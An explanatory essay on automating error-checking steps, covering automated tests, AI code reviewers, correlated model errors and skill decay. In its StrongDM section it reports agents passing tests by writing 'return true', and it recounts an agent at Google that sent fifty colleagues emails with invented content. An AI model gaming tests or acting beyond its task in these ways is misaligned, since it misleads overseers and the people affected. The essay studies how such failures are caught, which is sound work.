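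The effect of removing a step also depends on what the person doing it knew. The secretaries who copied orders lacked the training to recognize a bad one, so the hospital lost very little when it no longer needed them to do the copying. A newspaper that closes its copy desk loses people whose job is to question the text. Moving the desk to another city leaves people with the same skills doing the same task, which may be why the effect on corrections was so mixed. The loss of typesetters is harder to assess. They had no duty to question a story, but some had probably read the local news every working day for decades, and nobody measured what they noticed.

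Successful automation can also make the remaining staff worse at catching errors. Before the computer, staff in the three Brigham units caught 27 serious errors and missed 13, of which 5 injured a patient. In the last period, they caught one and missed two, both of which injured patients. Three errors are far too few to show that the staff had become worse at catching them, and patients were much safer than before. But nurses would now rarely see the dangerous orders they used to see regularly.

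Bates and colleagues cite a warning by two experts on human error, Senders and Moray, that people who seldom see an error come to believe that errors can't happen. Their example is a system that double-checked the settings for radiation treatment. It had an error rate of only 0.18%, and none of the errors it was known to have let through were severe. But 15% of the errors arose from using the system, mainly because operators assumed that the machine "had to be right" when it was wrong, even when they had important evidence against it.

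## Whether automated tests can replace what people noticed

A company that automates a finishing step can automate the checking too. But most tests find only faults that someone has already thought of, while a person handling the work sometimes notices a fault nobody expected.

### What each kind of test can find

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an answer someone worked out beforehand. A test of a payroll program might enter 40 hours at $20 an hour and expect $800. It will catch any later change that breaks this calculation. If nobody thought to test overtime, the program can get overtime wrong and still pass.

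Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, counted 14,446 AI-written code changes that had passed the tests of a widely used benchmark. A stricter set of tests rejected 18.6% of them. Some of the stricter tests require more than the task required, so not all of the rejected changes were wrong.

Automated tests can also be faulty. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found that the checking code released with one collection of short Python programs contained the expected answers but never compared anything with them, so a program that gave wrong answers could pass.

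Twill, a hiring marketplace where AI agents supervised by two people write most of the software, requires a test for every repair (Cate, 2026, *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory*). The agent must undo the repair, show that the test then fails, and restore the repair. Twill also has dozens of automatic rules that each "started as a bug or a near miss", so somebody had to notice each fault before anyone could write the rule. A company that removes the people who notice near misses will have to learn new rules from errors that reach customers.

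In a gradual release, a company gives a new version to perhaps 1% of its users. Software compares crashes, error messages and response times with those of the old version, and restores the old version if they get worse. This can catch faults that nobody predicted, because a crash shows up whatever caused it. But a wrong price that displays normally won't trigger a return to the old version unless someone has chosen a measurement that it affects. Rare faults are also hard to find this way. If a fault affects one user in 1,000 and 1,000 people have the new version, it will probably appear once or not at all, among many ordinary failures.

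Going back to the old version doesn't undo everything either. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) describes asking an AI agent at Google to create a button. The agent also clicked it, which sent fifty colleagues emails with invented content.

Data validation rules reject values that have the wrong type, fall outside a set range or appear twice. They can also compare totals, and a rule that counted cases in and out would have exposed England's missing COVID-19 cases. But an invented bill for $43.10 breaks none of these rules. Sometimes a person also has to interpret the numbers. Before Twill changes its live database, about 40 automatic checks count the rows the change will affect, and a person reviews the counts. Only someone who knows the business can tell that a count of 12,000 rows should be about 3,000.

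Reference matching catches invented papers because databases of publications have no record of them. A person has to check each reference that the software can't find, as Song (2026) did for the references in *When Does a Second Model Help?* Matching doesn't check whether a real paper supports the claim it is cited for. The Broussard quotation in Rosenbaum's book would have passed because the book he cited exists, even though her words came from a radio interview.

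### Software that no person reviews

StrongDM sells software that controls who can use a company's computer systems. In July 2025, its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, and two colleagues started a team in which people must not write or review code. Team members describe what the program should do, and AI agents write, test and revise it until the results are good enough.

Ordinary tests soon proved too weak, as McCarthy (2026) recounts in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing "return true", which reports success without doing the work. A test is weaker if the agent being tested can change it. The team therefore began using scenarios, which describe something a user wants to do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. An AI model judges the results, and the team calculates a score it calls satisfaction:

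satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs observed

Suppose 990 out of 1,000 runs succeed. The product may be ready to sell if the ten failures are slow screens, but not if one of them lets a dismissed employee keep her access to the payroll. The score is 99% in both cases, so somebody still has to look at the failures.

StrongDM's product works with other companies' services, so the team had agents build working copies of Okta (which manages employees' logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, describes the method in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*. The developers gave an agent the service's public documentation and required its copy to work with the software that outside programmers commonly use to connect to the real service. The copies let the team run thousands of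 scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on live systems.

If Slack's documentation leaves something out, the imitation Slack and StrongDM's own program may both contain the same mistake, and every scenario will pass. Someone who connected the product to the real Slack would quickly discover the mistake.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* discusses who is responsible if code that no person has read lets an intruder in. The customer might blame the three engineers, the company that made the AI model, or StrongDM. Telling customers how the software was made doesn't help them much, because no standard defines an adequate satisfaction score. The usual contracts disclaim liability in language written for software that people had reviewed. Stanford Law School also warns that the models that write the code and those that judge it may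 miss the same errors, and that engineers who stop reading code may be unable to repair it after a failure.

Liability matters, but it is partly separate from whether anyone catches the errors. StrongDM could name an engineer to answer for every release without that engineer ever finding a fault. The warning about shared blind spots is directly about how many errors get caught, and StrongDM has apparently published no defect or outage figures that would show whether it is justified.

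Delinea, which sells software for controlling access, has since bought StrongDM. In March 2026, Yubico (2026), a maker of physical security keys, announced a joint product with Delinea for AI software factories. It can require a person to use a key to approve a step, such as installing a new version for customers. Delinea evidently sees a market for human approval, but the announcement doesn't show that StrongDM's team changed its methods or that anything had gone wrong. The signature also doesn't prove that the person read anything before approving the step.

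Twill has published better outcome data. Between April and November 2026, the code changes it accepted rose from 31 to 931 a month, according to Cate. Urgent repairs to the live product did not rise in proportion. There were 8 in August, when the platform launched and real users exposed 7 defects, and 4 in November, only one of which fixed a defect. That is an impressive record for two people, but it includes only faults that somebody noticed and considered urgent.

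But Twill has kept several checks done by people. A person accepts or rejects the visual changes in each release, reviews the row counts, and signs in and clicks through the product after it goes live. Its results therefore support very thorough testing with a person at the end, but don't show what would happen without that person.

### A second model as the reviewer

An AI reviewer doesn't need a list of faults, so it might notice a fault nobody had described. VG and other newsrooms use one to check the headlines and search terms that another model suggests, and in October 2026 it rejected about one attempt in six. A journalist then checks the suggestion, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. Trattner points out that this order puts the cheapest checker first.

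VG's second model rejected one in six attempts, but the share of faulty attempts it caught could be much higher or lower. If a quarter of the attempts were faulty, it caught at most two thirds of the faulty ones, and fewer if some of its rejections were mistaken. To find that share, VG would have to count the faults that the journalists and editors still found and look for the ones they missed.

AI code review is now a commercial product. Anthropic launched a set of reviewing agents in November 2026, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*. Researchers have measured how often AI reviewers catch errors, and the rates vary enormously with the kind of error. Farrag gave six models short programs, some with planted bugs. The models accepted about 1% of the buggy programs and, when asked only for a verdict, rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. The task was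 easy because each program came with a written requirement and was short enough to check line by line.

Real software is harder to review. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, tested reviewers on 174 changes to open-source programs, each with a known defect. The best found about a third. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, even though 78.0% of its comments were useful, so a manager who judged it by its comments would greatly overestimate how many defects it catches. The strongest model in the test was GPT-5.2, so today's best models would probably do better.

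Shen and colleagues tested the newer Claude 5.5 models on 90 AI-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All the changes had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. It rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones. The two smaller models accepted about half of the wrong changes even at high effort.

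These figures may overstate the models' errors. For 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong, the task may not have required the missing behavior, so the models may have been right to accept some of them. The result still matters for finishing work, because a reviewer who comes after the tests mainly has to catch the errors that the tests missed, and those tend to be plausible.

AI reviewers may also be weakest where finishers are most useful. Finishers correct many trivial faults, and good ones know things that aren't in the file. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found that most models caught minor defects less often, especially trivial ones. *CR-Bench* (2026), the first version of the benchmark that Pereira and colleagues used, found that AI reviewers struggled with defects that depend on knowledge from outside the code change.

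A reviewer that edits the work can make it worse, just as a human finisher can. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models solve 116 programming problems and rewrite each other's solutions without running them. Claude Opus 4.7's rewrites raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that worked from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 rewrote Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13, so the share that worked fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. A company that adds a second model should therefore count the errors that model introduces as well as those it removes.

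### When a second model is an independent check

How much a second model adds depends on how often it misses the same errors as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If one model misses a share p₁ of the errors, the other misses p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

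Suppose one model misses 10% and the other 5%. If their misses are unrelated, ρ is zero and 0.5% gets past both. If the less accurate model also misses everything the more accurate one misses, 5% gets past both, and the less accurate model adds nothing.

Using models from two different companies, as many people recommend, helps a little, but the models still miss more of the same errors than independent models would. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models that judged whether claims were true, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity rather than its written answer. The average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, the formula turns these correlations into 2.9% and 2.2% of errors missed by both models. Even the lower figure is over four times the rate for independent models.

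In the experiment itself, the benefit of mixing model families was smaller still. Both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A company would often gain more by choosing a more accurate second model than by choosing one from a different family.

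Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth, when the average correlation between their errors is r, is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors may be differences of opinion.

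In a more practical experiment, Song used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. One model reviewing everything twice found 64 errors (42.7%). One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%), compared with about 96 if the two had been independent. Both models missed the other 65. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. GPT-5.4 was much better at finding false facts (58%) than missing functions (21%), which fits Kuhn's suggestion that omissions are especially hard to find.

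Asking the same model again may add almost nothing. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's reviews at high effort, and Opus gave the same verdict every time.

The evidence given to a second model seems to matter more than who made the model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment in which different models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% for checks using independent sources. The reason is the same as in Amazon's disputed case, where a senior engineer reading the same outdated wiki would have approved the same bad advice. A second model can catch the invented $43.10 in an AI-made spreadsheet if it compares the spreadsheet with the scanned bills, but probably can't if it has only the spreadsheet.

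### What good tests do to human skill

A company might automate the checking and keep its experienced staff in case the software fails. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, explain why those staff may no longer be much help. In their model, an organization decides how much to spend on keeping people able to find a certain kind of error. If it tolerates false alarms on 5% of good work, then

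share of errors detected = Φ(√(b + k + g) − 1.645)

Here b is the evidence available without special training, k is the staff's trained skill, g is the evidence from the automated checker, and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Skill and software add up inside the same formula, so the more one contributes, the less the other can add.

Suppose the staff have little training (b = 0.25 and k = 0.48). With a weak checker (g = 2.25), one more unit of skill raises detection from 53% to 64%. With a strong checker (g = 16), it raises detection from 99.3% to 99.5%. A sensible manager will pay for training in the first case and may not in the second. But if the strong checker fails, the same unit of skill would raise detection from 21.5% to 37%.

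The table shows what happens in Gan and Gan's simulation when organizations choose their spending and the checker then fails after working well for a long time.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detected while it works | Detected when it first fails | Detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
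| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the simulation, the organization with the best software is the least prepared to lose it. This happens even though its managers foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every missed error.

The result depends on three conditions. First, human skill must add something while the checker works, not only in emergencies. Second, more evidence must bring diminishing returns. In this model, it always does if the organization tolerates false alarms on more than about 2.3% of good work. With a stricter limit, better software still lowers the value of skill if it can find at least half of the errors without trained staff. Third, the organization must let practice decline without replacing it with effective training. The effect can reverse with tools that make an expert's interpretation more valuable.

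Training takes time to work, and existing skill keeps fading in the meantime. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure. To avoid falling below the required level before then, they must start with at least 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37, times that level. Retraining after the failure can't improve decisions staff make before the training takes effect. Until then, they can detect more problems by accepting more false alarms. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% raises the worst-prepared organization's detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6%.

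These figures are simulated, but there is some real evidence from medicine. In a colonoscopy study cited by Gan and Gan, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI detection and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain some of the drop. US nuclear regulators already require practice. A reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active.

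The argument for preserving a finishing step applies only when the people doing it catch errors and learn to recognize them by handling the work. Hospitals, for example, had little checking skill to lose when secretaries stopped copying drug orders.

Another assumption in the model is that people know when the checker has failed. A test that no longer compares anything still passes, so a company has to keep checking that its tests work.

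### Comparing the test with the person

A company can find out what it would lose before it automates a finishing step. For a month or two, it can have the finisher log every factual correction, with a few words on how she noticed the error, and save each file as it was before she worked on it. It can then run the proposed test on the saved files to see how many of the errors she corrected it would have caught. These errors are valuable for testing because nobody had to think of them in advance.

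The log leaves out whatever she missed, so the company also needs to plant errors like those its AI system makes. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives good examples for research papers, such as changing a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in the introduction but not in the results, reversing a trend, or turning "performs comparably to prior methods" into a claim to beat them all. The company should include clean files too, because a test that flags everything would catch every planted error.

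The finisher and the test then check identical copies, each without access to the other's results. Suppose a publisher plants 200 errors.

| | Finisher caught it | Finisher missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Test caught it | 65 | 75 |
| Test missed it | 15 | 45 |

Of 200 errors, the test catches 140 (70%) and the finisher 80 (40%). If the publisher can keep only one, it should choose the test, which leaves 60 errors instead of 120. Keeping both leaves 45. The finisher catches 15 of the 60 errors the test misses, or 25%, so she adds less than her overall catch rate of 40% suggests.

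The publisher should then read those 15 errors. If 12 of them are captions under the wrong photograph, it could have her check only the captions, or look for a test that compares captions with the photographers' records. If the 15 have nothing in common, no single rule will replace her. The publisher should also consider how serious the errors are, since catching one wrong dose might justify her salary when catching 15 clumsy phrases might not.

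The numbers will be rough. With 15 catches out of 60, her true catch rate for the errors the test misses could easily be anywhere from 16% to 37%. The publisher should also spread the planted errors over many files. Several errors in one file aren't separate trials, because a finisher who is tired that afternoon may miss them all. *We Fixed the Scorer First* withdrew its finding from planted defects after correcting for this kind of clustering.

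If the test does better than the finisher, the publisher can still have her do one report in ten by hand, without seeing the test's results. This keeps her in practice, and her corrections will show when the AI system has started making a kind of error that the test doesn't cover.
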